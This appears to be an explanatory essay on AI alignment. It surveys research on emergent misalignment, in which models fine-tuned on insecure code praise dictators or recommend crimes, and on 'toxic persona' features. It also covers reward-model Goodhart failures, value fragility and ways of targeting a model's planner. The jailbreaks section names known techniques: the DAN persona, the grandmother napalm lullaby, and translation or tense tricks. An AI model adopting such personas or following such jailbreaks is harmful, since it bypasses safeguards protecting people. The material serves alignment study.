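The best evidence for a large evaluative cluster came from an accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code, and the models began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The experiment, as Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describe it, went like this:

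1. Start with a model that already behaves as a helpful assistant.
2. Train it further on 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplies code with security holes. This extra training on a small, specialised set of examples is called fine-tuning.
3. Ask the model questions about other subjects. Some of its answers now praise dictators or recommend crimes.
4. Repeat the training with the same kind of code, but present it as material for a course on computer security. Most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappears.

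The fourth step shows that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause misaligned answers, since the two sets of examples contain almost the same text but differ in what they suggest about the assistant who wrote it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. Its measured size depended on the questions, with misaligned answers making up 20% of the total on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

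Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why training on a narrow task can change unrelated behaviour. The first is that training acts as evidence about an author. A model that learned from human writing has had to infer what sort of person wrote each text, and someone who knowingly supplies dangerous code is probably untrustworthy in other matters too. The second is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour.

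*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, supports the first explanation. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that did most to push the original model towards misalignment responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to prompts meant to change which character the model is playing. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature because it seemed to represent a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait.

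*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models, including some for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Activating one feature in a normal model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in a misaligned model nearly restored normal behaviour. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text that most activated these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

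Nadaf looked for such a character in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model read identical responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as careful. The difference in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random sets would overlap by less than 0.001. Blocking the shared directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

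This is about as direct as evidence for an existing "reckless speaker" representation could be, but it comes from one model. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment didn't separate that fault from the broader misalignment. In Nadaf's own runs with code, the models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often than those trained on the insecure version, so the contrast that made the original result interesting did not appear.

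### How general the direction is

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately trained misaligned models with different faults and found three shared locations among their attention heads, the components that move information between words. Activations at those locations in one model could partly replace those in another. Soligo and colleagues had earlier reported that models trained on different kinds of bad advice developed very similar misalignment directions, with most cosines above 0.8.

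Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that any such direction is general. They took directions from models trained on a wider range of material, and their results include these:

| Model | One model's training | The other model's training | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
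| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same medical advice, written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes, written as code | −0.12 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice made it *more* misaligned. The row on tastes is also hard to reconcile with a moral interpretation. In a typical example, the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. This taste is harmless, but the resulting direction is very close to the one from dangerous medical advice. Both sets of examples have the same conversational format, and perhaps both give the impression of an assistant most people wouldn't want.

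Li and colleagues could also predict where the bad behaviour would appear. They gave misaligned models 822 prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the training examples in the original model's activations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This pattern did not appear when they told a normal model to play an evil character. The result is good evidence against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model to a villain. It is weaker evidence against a milder account, in which training makes a villainous character more likely, especially in settings similar to the training examples.

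Soligo and colleagues have also argued, in a 2026 paper that Li and colleagues cite, that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task. One possible reason is that "give reckless advice" is a shorter rule than "give reckless advice about medicine and careful advice about everything else". If the network already has a compact representation of a reckless adviser, training can strengthen it and fit every example, whereas the narrow rule needs an extra condition that no example rewards. If the claim is right, it is some of the best evidence that faults form a cluster. The results on distance suggest that the cluster fades out gradually.

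Some researchers question emergent misalignment itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples, but that the length of the responses in the training data explained most of this. When lengths were matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores another explanation, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, so the assistant loses its distinctness more than it turns into a villain.

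At best, the cluster represents "bad assistants". Stories contain many villains who resemble one another, so learning the type helps a system predict text. But people who aren't villains still disagree about what is good. Terri Schiavo's husband and her parents all presumably wanted what was right for her, and a direction that separates decent people from villains would put them on the same side. An assistant also couldn't use that direction to decide whether to throw Frank's cigarettes away. It might help engineers keep a model from playing a villain, but the model could still play many other characters with very different values.

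### Whether a model's own choices fit together

Testing a model's own preferences, if it has any, requires a different method, in which the model chooses between outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked language models to make many such choices and checked whether a single *utility function*, a rating of outcomes like the U(o) in the earlier formula, could account for them. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no utility function, because no ratings of the three drinks would fit all three preferences.

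Three outcomes form three pairs, and choosing one outcome from each pair can produce eight patterns of choice. Six of these fit a ranking, so a model choosing at random would look consistent three times out of four. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs and about 35 trillion possible patterns, of which 3.6 million fit a ranking, or roughly one in ten million. High consistency over many outcomes is therefore very unlikely to be luck.

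Mazeika and colleagues report that models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They infer that the models are developing value systems that their developers never explicitly programmed, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to control those values.

However, a model could also give consistent answers by predicting what a typical assistant would choose, or what people in general would say. Averaging a thousand people's ratings of ten outcomes would put the outcomes in a perfectly consistent order, even if no single person held those preferences. More capable models might therefore be more consistent only because they predict better.

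One critic, writing in an online discussion of model safety, argues that a language model has no single set of preferences because it can simulate many characters, each with its own. If so, Mazeika and colleagues measured the preferences of one character, the assistant. This could be tested directly by giving the model the same choices while it plays several different characters, and checking whether any preferences stay the same. The critic's view may be too strong, since all of a model's characters could share some tendency, but choices made by only one of them wouldn't reveal it.

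Xu and colleagues' results give two more reasons for caution. Their steering changed which of the two answer positions the model favoured, so a choice between A and B may depend partly on the order of the options. They also asked models the same questions ten times, and the choices varied more when the probes for duties and consequences gave confident but conflicting readings. The correlation was moderate, at about 0.3 to 0.36 in three models, and harder questions could cause both the conflict and the variation. Still, an overall consistency score could hide instability in the dilemmas where a system's values matter most.

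A coherent set of preferences might also be a terrible one. The machine that wanted a million smiling dolls had entirely consistent preferences.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A post from February 2026, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, treats jailbreaks as a test of the claim that capable learners will naturally converge on human values. The rule "don't help people do things that will obviously cause serious harm" is simple and common in human writing, and companies have spent years training models to follow it, so if models learned any value easily, it should be this one. But people have regularly jailbroken new models within days by translating a request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or hiding it in a maths problem. Anyone who followed the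 rule would recognise that these changes don't make a request for something like a nerve gas recipe any less dangerous.

The post concludes that the models probably understood the rule but learned narrower habits that produced refusals in training. Zhao and colleagues' experiments support this. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal largely intact, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly affected the harm signal either. The researchers used the harm signal to build a detector for dangerous requests, which did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for that job, or better. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for wording that fooled it, so these results only show that it resists existing jailbreaks.

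Jailbreaks of this sort are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a representation of harm, and much better evidence that a model can have one without acting on it. Bensinger's genie likewise understands what its owner wants but doesn't act on that understanding.

One reply to the post was that jailbreaks show that alignment is imperfect, not that it is absent. Another pointed out that many jailbreaks work by changing the character. A famous one tells the model that it is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". On this account, the helpful assistant is still well behaved but is no longer the one answering. Andreoletti accepted that it makes more sense to call a character aligned than to call a model aligned, but replied that the safety of the whole system is what matters. Alignment by default would require a good character to be both easy to train and easy to keep in charge, and jailbreaks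 are strong evidence that keeping it in charge is not easy.

Other jailbreaks leave the character in place and lie to it. In a well-known example, the user says their late, beloved grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby, and asks to hear it again. A commenter argued that the assistant's moral reasoning is sound, since repeating a recipe to someone who already knows it would do little harm and might comfort them, and that its mistake is believing the story. That such excuses work at all suggests that the model represents human moral reasons and responds to them. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter and calling it "misalignment"* argues that these tricks are misuse by clever users, and that con artists also get people to act against their values.

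But some jailbreaks are apparent gibberish that a program found by trial and error. These can't work by giving the model a false excuse, because they contain no excuse. Even readable jailbreaks often become much less effective when someone paraphrases them, which suggests that they don't work through their argument alone. So a model's behaviour seems to depend on both its moral concepts and accidental features of the wording, and a determined attacker can exploit either.

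### Cases that test a concept's edge

Jailbreaks mostly involve requests that everyone agrees are harmful, so they don't test whether a model's concept of harm or honesty has the same boundary as ours in unfamiliar cases. The theory of natural latents hasn't been tested much on such concepts either. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes testing the theory by working in detail through a standard list of examples, from a particular ball called Bluey, through dogs in general, to monogamy and consciousness. The post reports no results.

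A reader suggested adding honesty but doubted the concept would make sense to a superintelligence. People who set ant traps make the ants believe they are carrying food home when it is poison. We wouldn't usually call this dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. A superintelligent system might think of us the same way.

Others brought up war, where an ambush deceives the enemy but many people would hesitate to call it dishonest. Waving a white flag and then opening fire is dishonest, because both sides rely on being able to surrender. One commenter thought that "dishonest" includes the judgement that an act is bad, so we don't use it for deceptions we approve of.

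The ant trap, the ambush and the false surrender would make a good test of an honesty direction, because in each case someone deliberately creates a false belief. A direction that tracked only deception would respond to all three, while one that matched the human concept of honesty would respond strongly to the false surrender and much less to the others.

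## What happens to a loose target as the system learns and optimises

If a chat assistant's honesty direction also responded to ant traps, the mistake would rarely matter, because few conversations depend on ant traps. An inexact target could matter much more in a superintelligent system. The system would keep learning, which might change the terms that define the target. It would also search through enormous numbers of plans, and a search for the highest score tends to find the cases where the target and human values differ.

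### Carrying a goal into a new world model

A system's ontology is the set of things and properties its world model uses to describe the world. If the system replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal that refers to something in the old one may no longer refer to anything. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

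The agent's makers could instead define its goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate the readings.

He works through a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. To carry its goal over, it needs a map φ that gives, for each new square *s*, the probability that *s* corresponds to each old square *r*. The new utility is the average

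U_new(s) = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U_old(r).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from the old model to the new one. If both maps are good, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. For example, the agent could translate its position in the new model into the old one, predict there what a step to the left would do, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. A program adjusts both maps to minimise the differences between these predictions and the differences in what the agent would see.

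The table shows his best result from ten runs. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal, that of standing on the old square 2.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because the agent can see when it reaches the right end. The other goal is split because the middle squares all look the same, so the map gives square 3 half the full value, although the agent's makers may have had a definite opinion about that square. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

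### Diamonds and human flourishing

In a standard example, which Soares also discusses, engineers want an AI to make diamonds. They define a diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four others, and write a tool that finds carbon atoms in the AI's world model. Then the AI learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms, so every plan gets a score of zero and the AI has no reason to prefer one to another.

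A better tool could look for nuclei with six protons, but it would find several kinds of carbon. About 99% of natural carbon has six neutrons, and nearly all the rest has seven. A very rare form, carbon-14, has eight and decays into nitrogen, with half of it gone after about 5,700 years. Whether a crystal of carbon-14 should count as a diamond depends on what the diamond is for, since the decay would hardly matter in a drill bit but would matter to someone who wanted the diamond to last a million years.

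Even so, "diamond" is an easy case. The isotopes of carbon behave almost identically in chemistry, so any sensible translation would correctly identify nearly every existing diamond.

"Human flourishing" could split much more seriously. An AI might begin with one variable for how well Ruth is doing, because her mood, her health and her control over her own life usually rise and fall together. After learning more about the brain, it might discover drugs that improve her mood but weaken her control, and replace the single variable with one for each of the three. A map like de Blanc's would weight the new variables by how well they reproduced the old model's predictions. If the old variable mostly predicted what Ruth said when asked how she was, her mood would get most of the weight. The method would not ensure that the weights matched how much she cares about each.

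In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes considers a plan to make an AI want human flourishing. He doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future, meaning one much better than today's world but not necessarily the best possible.

One reason for doubt is that people don't apply the concept of flourishing from a fixed pattern. When Ruth asks whether some new way of life would count as flourishing, she can consult her feelings and her moral reasoning afresh. An AI that had stored the concept as a pattern would have only that pattern and whatever it could work out about people. A reader of this argument replied that current AIs already extend human moral judgements to new situations rather well. They may be able to do this because they learned by imitating people, and it is unclear whether the ability would survive if an AI later rebuilt its concepts through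 its own discoveries.

People go through ontological crises too. For example, they learn that tables are mostly empty space and still want tables. De Blanc suggests studying how people manage this, since an AI meant to serve human values might need to reinterpret those values as people would.

### Choosing the best of a million options

Even if a system's ontology never changed, it might choose options so extreme that its target stopped being a good guide. How much harm this does depends on the kind of errors in the target.

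In the mildest case, an option's true value V and its score on the proxy are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and the two have the same straight-line relationship everywhere. If their correlation is 0.9 and both are measured in standard deviations from the average, an option with a score of *p* has an expected true value of 0.9*p*. If a system picks the highest-scoring of a million options, that option's score will be about 4.9, so its expected true value is about 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.4.

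A system that could choose by true value would get 4.9. Choosing by the imperfect proxy lowers this by half a standard deviation, but the chosen option is still better than all but about five in every million. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would give an expected value of 2.4. On these assumptions, searching harder always helps, and the target can be fairly loose.

The weak point is the assumption that the straight line continues at high scores. Checking the proxy on a thousand ordinary options would turn up only one or two scores above 3, so it would reveal very little about what happens at 4.9.

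### Rare but enormous errors

The next example changes only the errors. The score is U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and the unit is the spread of true values. One option in a hundred has an error of at least 1, and errors become eight times rarer each time their size doubles. The remaining errors are slightly smaller than before, so the correlation is still 0.9.

| Number of options | Winner's expected true value with normal errors | Winner's expected true value with occasional huge errors |
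|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 1 million | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 billion | 5.5 | 0.02 |

Among a million options, the largest error is typically about 24, and no option has a true value much above 5. The winner is therefore almost always an option with a huge error, and its true value is close to that of an option chosen at random. The result is even worse with a billion options. We could not predict this from the correlation alone.

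Statisticians call errors like these *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential decay. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how such errors affect a common way of training language models. Developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty is meant to keep the language model close to answers on which the reward model is reliable. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

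Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed. For any reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some version of the model earns more than that reward while diverging less than that from the original. If true value isn't heavy-tailed, its average stays close to where it started, so the extra reward comes almost entirely from error. They named this failure after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

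The proof moves a tiny share of the answers to where the rewards are enormous. Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³.

1. Make 1% of the model's answers ones with rewards above 1,000. This raises the average reward by about 15, and the KL divergence is about 0.15.
2. Instead, make one answer in 100,000 an answer with a reward above a million. The average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is now about 0.0003.
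3. Continue in the same way, and the divergence can get as close to zero as we like.

This trick doesn't work if high rewards become exponentially rare. If the chance of a reward above *t* is e^(−*t*), giving 1% of the answers rewards above 1,000 would raise the average reward by about 10, but the divergence would also be about 10.

In the favourable case, true value rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove this when neither value nor error is heavy-tailed, the two are independent, and value has no upper bound. Their counterexample shows how much independence matters. Suppose the proxy scores options exactly right unless their true value is within one standard deviation of the average. Its scores for these middling options have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet about one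 option in 800 is a middling one with a score above 6, while only one in a billion has a true value that high. However high a score the system selects for, the expected true value of the options it selects never rises much above 1.

They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards looked light-tailed. They searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly and found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best result for 1% of answers would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and reward models have changed since 2024.

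The theorems also don't imply that training will find the harmful versions. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence, perhaps with good results. Developers could also cap the reward to rule out extreme errors, but the cap would introduce another error if the true stakes are unlimited. For example, a share-trading system with a capped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

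### Things the target leaves out

A proxy without any huge errors can also do damage if it omits things that compete for resources with the things it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is very hard to measure, so they set the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The paper represents the limits on attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

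With an invented starting point, and no quantity able to fall below zero, the system might go through these stages.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true total rises along with the proxy, because revenue and engagement start so low that raising them is worth some loss of diversity and well-being. After the midpoint the proxy keeps improving, but the true total falls and ends up lower than it was at the start.

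Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the system settles on a final state, every quantity its target leaves out is at the lowest possible level. If an omitted quantity were any higher, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources for something in the target.

They also prove that the final result can be as bad as we like, under these assumptions:

- people want more of every attribute, and the proxy increases with each attribute it includes;
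- every attribute uses up a shared resource;
- pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to be disastrous;
- the target never changes, and the system eventually pushes it as high as it can go.

Because the problem depends on these assumptions, there are several ways to avoid it. If the system can hold everything outside the target constant, an improvement in the target is a real improvement. People can also keep changing the target so that it always includes what matters most at the moment. In the example, they would switch partway from rewarding revenue to rewarding well-being. This guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with the changes to its target.

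The assumption about competition is also too pessimistic in some cases. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. In the same way, a system that needed healthy workers might look after them even if its target didn't include health, but only for as long as it needed them.

### The claim that value is fragile

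In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morality in detail. For example, a system that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might give people one perfect experience and repeat it forever. A system that left out the value we place on consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

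Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that these examples set a whole component of value to zero. They are weak evidence about smaller errors, the kind we should expect from a system that has learned from a lot of data.

A small calculation shows how different the two kinds of error can be. Suppose 100 units of resources can be split between pleasure and novelty, and the result is worth pleasure^0.6 × novelty^0.4, so each is worthless without the other.

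| What the system maximises | Pleasure | Novelty | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct formula | 60 | 40 | 51 |
| The formula with the two weights swapped | 40 | 60 | 47 |
| Pleasure alone | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the weights is a substantial mistake, but a system that optimises perfectly for the swapped weights loses only 8% of the worth. If it leaves out novelty, it loses all of it. Yudkowsky is right about this formula if a trained system might miss an ingredient entirely, and Grace is right if it would only misjudge the proportions.

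Adding something to the target may be less dangerous than leaving something out. *On the fragility of values* argues that a system maximising human values plus some unrelated quantity could still run a good world if that quantity is small by human standards. For example, if the quantity can never add more than 1 point to the total, the system would never give up more than 1 point of human value to get it. The essay concludes that values are fragile while someone is trying to define them, but reasonably robust once someone has spelled them out in full. A trained concept with small distortions might be closer to the robust case, but only if nothing important is missing.

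### Faces without noses

Grace compares human values to human faces. Faces could be called fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look human, but networks that learn to generate faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A child might forget it when drawing a face from memory, and Grace thinks that forgetting boredom is the same sort of mistake, made by a person writing down human values from memory. Writing values down was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky wrote his essay than it is now.

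Critics answered that producing a typical face is different from finding the image that a network rates as *most* face-like. Grace's examples came from a kind of system in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. Searching for the image that the discriminator scores highest may well produce something grotesque.

A defender of Grace's comparison replied that we can also ask the generator for its most probable face, and the result is normal. That is true, but a planner looks for the option that scores highest, which may not be the most probable one. The most probable essay, for example, could be a single word repeated to the end of the page. Someone who wants an excellent essay looks for the one that scores highest for quality, and so needs a judge of quality that stays accurate even for very strange essays. A system choosing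 between possible futures would need the same kind of judge.

Grace's comparison shows that a learned concept can include all the important features of a complicated thing, even when nobody can list them. This weakens the argument that a system would overlook boredom. But it gives little reason to trust the concept's highest scores, because a network can produce a million ordinary faces without relying on those scores.

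An intelligent system also might not chase those scores. People have something like a detector for potential friends, but nobody's deepest wish is to meet whatever would trigger it most strongly. The image that most strongly triggered our face detectors would probably look horrible, and we don't seek it out. People can use a concept to recognise good things without trying to trigger it as strongly as possible. Whether an AI would do the same depends on how its designers connect the concept to its choices.

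### Whether other people's values would be a catastrophe

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith points out that the argument for fragility isn't specific to AI. The argument is that two sets of values which agree in ordinary cases diverge under extreme optimisation. If any small difference in values is enough to cause this, the argument should also apply to differences between people.

Some of his friends, for instance, see nothing wrong with repeating the best possible experience forever or living in a machine that simulates a perfect life, two of the futures Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, resemble negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss and the second might leave it empty.

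Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Between two stations near the centre, it doesn't matter which line you take. Further out, one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the argument's most extreme implication, that everyone else's values would lead to disaster by your standards, and perhaps your own values would too after you had read a moving book. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than a system that only maximised paperclips, and that we need to know much more about when and why similar values lead to different outcomes.

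One possible way out is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Another possible way out is that people's selfish wants are limited, so even a very selfish person who had a galaxy would share most of it. But if limited wants make people safe, designers could try to give an AI limited wants too.

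Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same comparison. Human values occupy a region rather than a single point, and even one person might end up in different parts of it after different periods of reflection. If an AI's values fell inside that region, the result should be no worse on average than leaving the future to other people. Nobody knows how far off an AI's values could be and still be close enough.

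AI Impacts, a research group, treats the human version as a separate argument that AI is risky, because AI may give some people the power to bring about futures that most others would hate. It also lists the objection that this would apply to any technology that empowers people.

Carlsmith's comparison seems to refute the claim that *every* small difference is fatal, unless we also consider most people's values catastrophic. But it doesn't show that an AI's errors would resemble the differences between people. Most people want health, company and some novelty but weigh them differently, much like the system with swapped weights. A network might instead lack something that all of them share.

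### How tight the target must be

The number of options a system considers gives a rough idea of how accurate its target must be. A trap is a worthless option that scores higher than any good one. If engineers check 3,000 random options and find no traps, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one option in 1,000 is a trap.

For weak optimisation, that would usually be enough. If the system chooses between ten options of the same kind, the chance that they include a trap is at most about 1%. But a million options could include a thousand traps, and one is enough for the system to go wrong. To keep the chance at 1%, traps would have to be rarer than one in 100 million, and it would take about 300 million random checks to confirm this. A real system wouldn't choose its options at random, and a search guided by the score might find traps much faster.

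Under weak optimisation, a target can be a loose cluster with debatable boundaries, as long as it covers what people care about in familiar cases. Moderate errors in its weights should do little harm, and people can correct the target as they see the results.

Strong optimisation requires much more of the target, which must include everything important that competes for resources and could fall disastrously low. The target must also avoid rare, enormous errors and keep its meaning when the system's ontology changes. The exact weights on different values may matter less if people want some of everything. If they don't, small differences in weight can decide the whole outcome. For example, a system that gets slightly more credit for pleasure than for novelty may devote all its resources to pleasure.

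We might also be unable to correct the system after its first serious test. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that less human-like motives would make it harder to ensure that an AI behaves safely in new circumstances on the first critical try.

How strongly future systems will optimise is a separate question. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system has. Grace describes a range from a thermostat to something that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She doubts that customers would want a system near the far end, because most employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Her point about what people would choose to buy is reasonable, but competition might still push developers further than customers or the public would like.

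## Ways of pointing a system, and narrower targets

Developers have to give a future system a target, whether it optimises weakly or strongly. Researchers have proposed several ways to build that target from concepts the system has already learned, and some depend more than others on how tight those concepts are. Suppose a company is building a superintelligent assistant to look after Ruth, the retired nurse.

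### Rewiring the planner

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, describes the most direct method, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would take three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the intended target, such as human values or what the user intends.
2. Find the part of the system that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that part so that it searches for plans that achieve the target.

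The method assumes that the system has a general search process, one that works for many different goals. A route planner, for example, has one. It might score a partial route by adding the distance travelled so far to the straight-line distance still to go. If the destination is 3 km east and 4 km north of the route's current end, the straight-line distance is 5 km. If the driver picks a new destination 6 km east and 8 km north of that point, the same formula gives 10 km, and nothing else in the planner has to change.

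In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth pointed out that people have something similar. He mentioned a man who had to build a prototype of an office, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. The man could direct the same general ability at each job.

A critic replied that a system able to do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of the work is coming up with those few. If Ruth's assistant had learned to come up with plans for making money, choosing the one that was best for Ruth might not help her much. Wentworth answered that a capable system would also use its search on each smaller problem within a plan, so engineers would only have to replace the outermost goal. The critic accepted that this could work in a system built that way, but still expected real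 systems to be more specialised.

Another critic gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which uses tables showing which endgame positions win. These tables would be useless if Stockfish were retargeted to collect as many pawns as possible. A retargeted AI might similarly lose its best shortcuts and then be outcompeted by AIs that nobody had retargeted. One reply was that systems this specialised wouldn't be general intelligences. Another was that if developers could retarget every relevant AI, even an inefficient pursuit of human values might be good enough, depending on how fierce the competition is.

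Rewiring the planner also requires a fairly precise concept. According to *the pointer resolution problem*, a system learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of what we care about may be very fuzzy. A rough idea of Ruth's happiness might be enough to predict her shopping, but a powerful search for plans that satisfy that idea could find ones that make her miserable.

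Wentworth doesn't think the method is reliable enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. In a much weaker system, the target might instead stop working when the system revises its ontology. He expects engineers would have to write the target using the system's concepts rather than find it ready-made. They would probably have to repeat the rewiring during training, before the system became dangerous. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier to express than "human values".

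If the method worked, developers would set the system's goal directly. This would remove the inner alignment problem, in which a system ends up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. The developers would still have to choose the right goal, which is the outer alignment problem.

### Feedback that is good enough but not too good

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how a system might come to pursue human values without anyone locating them in its world model. Developers train the system to predict the world, and it forms a simple representation of human values. They then train it on feedback about what people want. If all goes well, the system gets good feedback by using the representation it already has.

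But feedback is only a proxy for values. Ruth might give the assistant five stars for a cheerful report on her garden because she hasn't seen the dead roses behind the shed. Like the human simulator in the diamond example, a rule that predicts her ratings exactly would fit the training data better than one based on what she wants.

Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough for the system to learn that its model of human values is useful, but too poor for it to learn how people collected the data. The system would then use that model as a stand-in for the developers' imperfect measure of human values.

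A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training favours the rule that gives the shortest description of the ratings, counting the rule itself and the ratings it gets wrong. The system has about 1,000 concepts it could use, so singling out the one for Ruth's values takes 10 bits of evidence. A rule for how she fills in the form is 50 bits longer. It disagrees with her values on one rating in 100, while an unrelated concept disagrees with them on half the ratings.

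Suppose also that a share *e* of the ratings are wrong at random, perhaps because Ruth presses the wrong button. Each rating on which two rules disagree then provides, on average,

(1 − 2e) · log₂((1 − e)/e)

bits of evidence for the rule that really produced the ratings. That is about 2.5 bits if 10% of the ratings are random mistakes, but only 0.12 bits if 40% are.

| Random mistakes | Ratings needed to single out her values | Ratings after which the form-filling rule wins |
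|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 8 | About 2,000 |
| 40% | About 170 | About 43,000 |

With 10,000 ratings, the system would settle on the form-filling rule if 10% of them were mistakes and on Ruth's values if 40% were, so worse data would produce a better goal.

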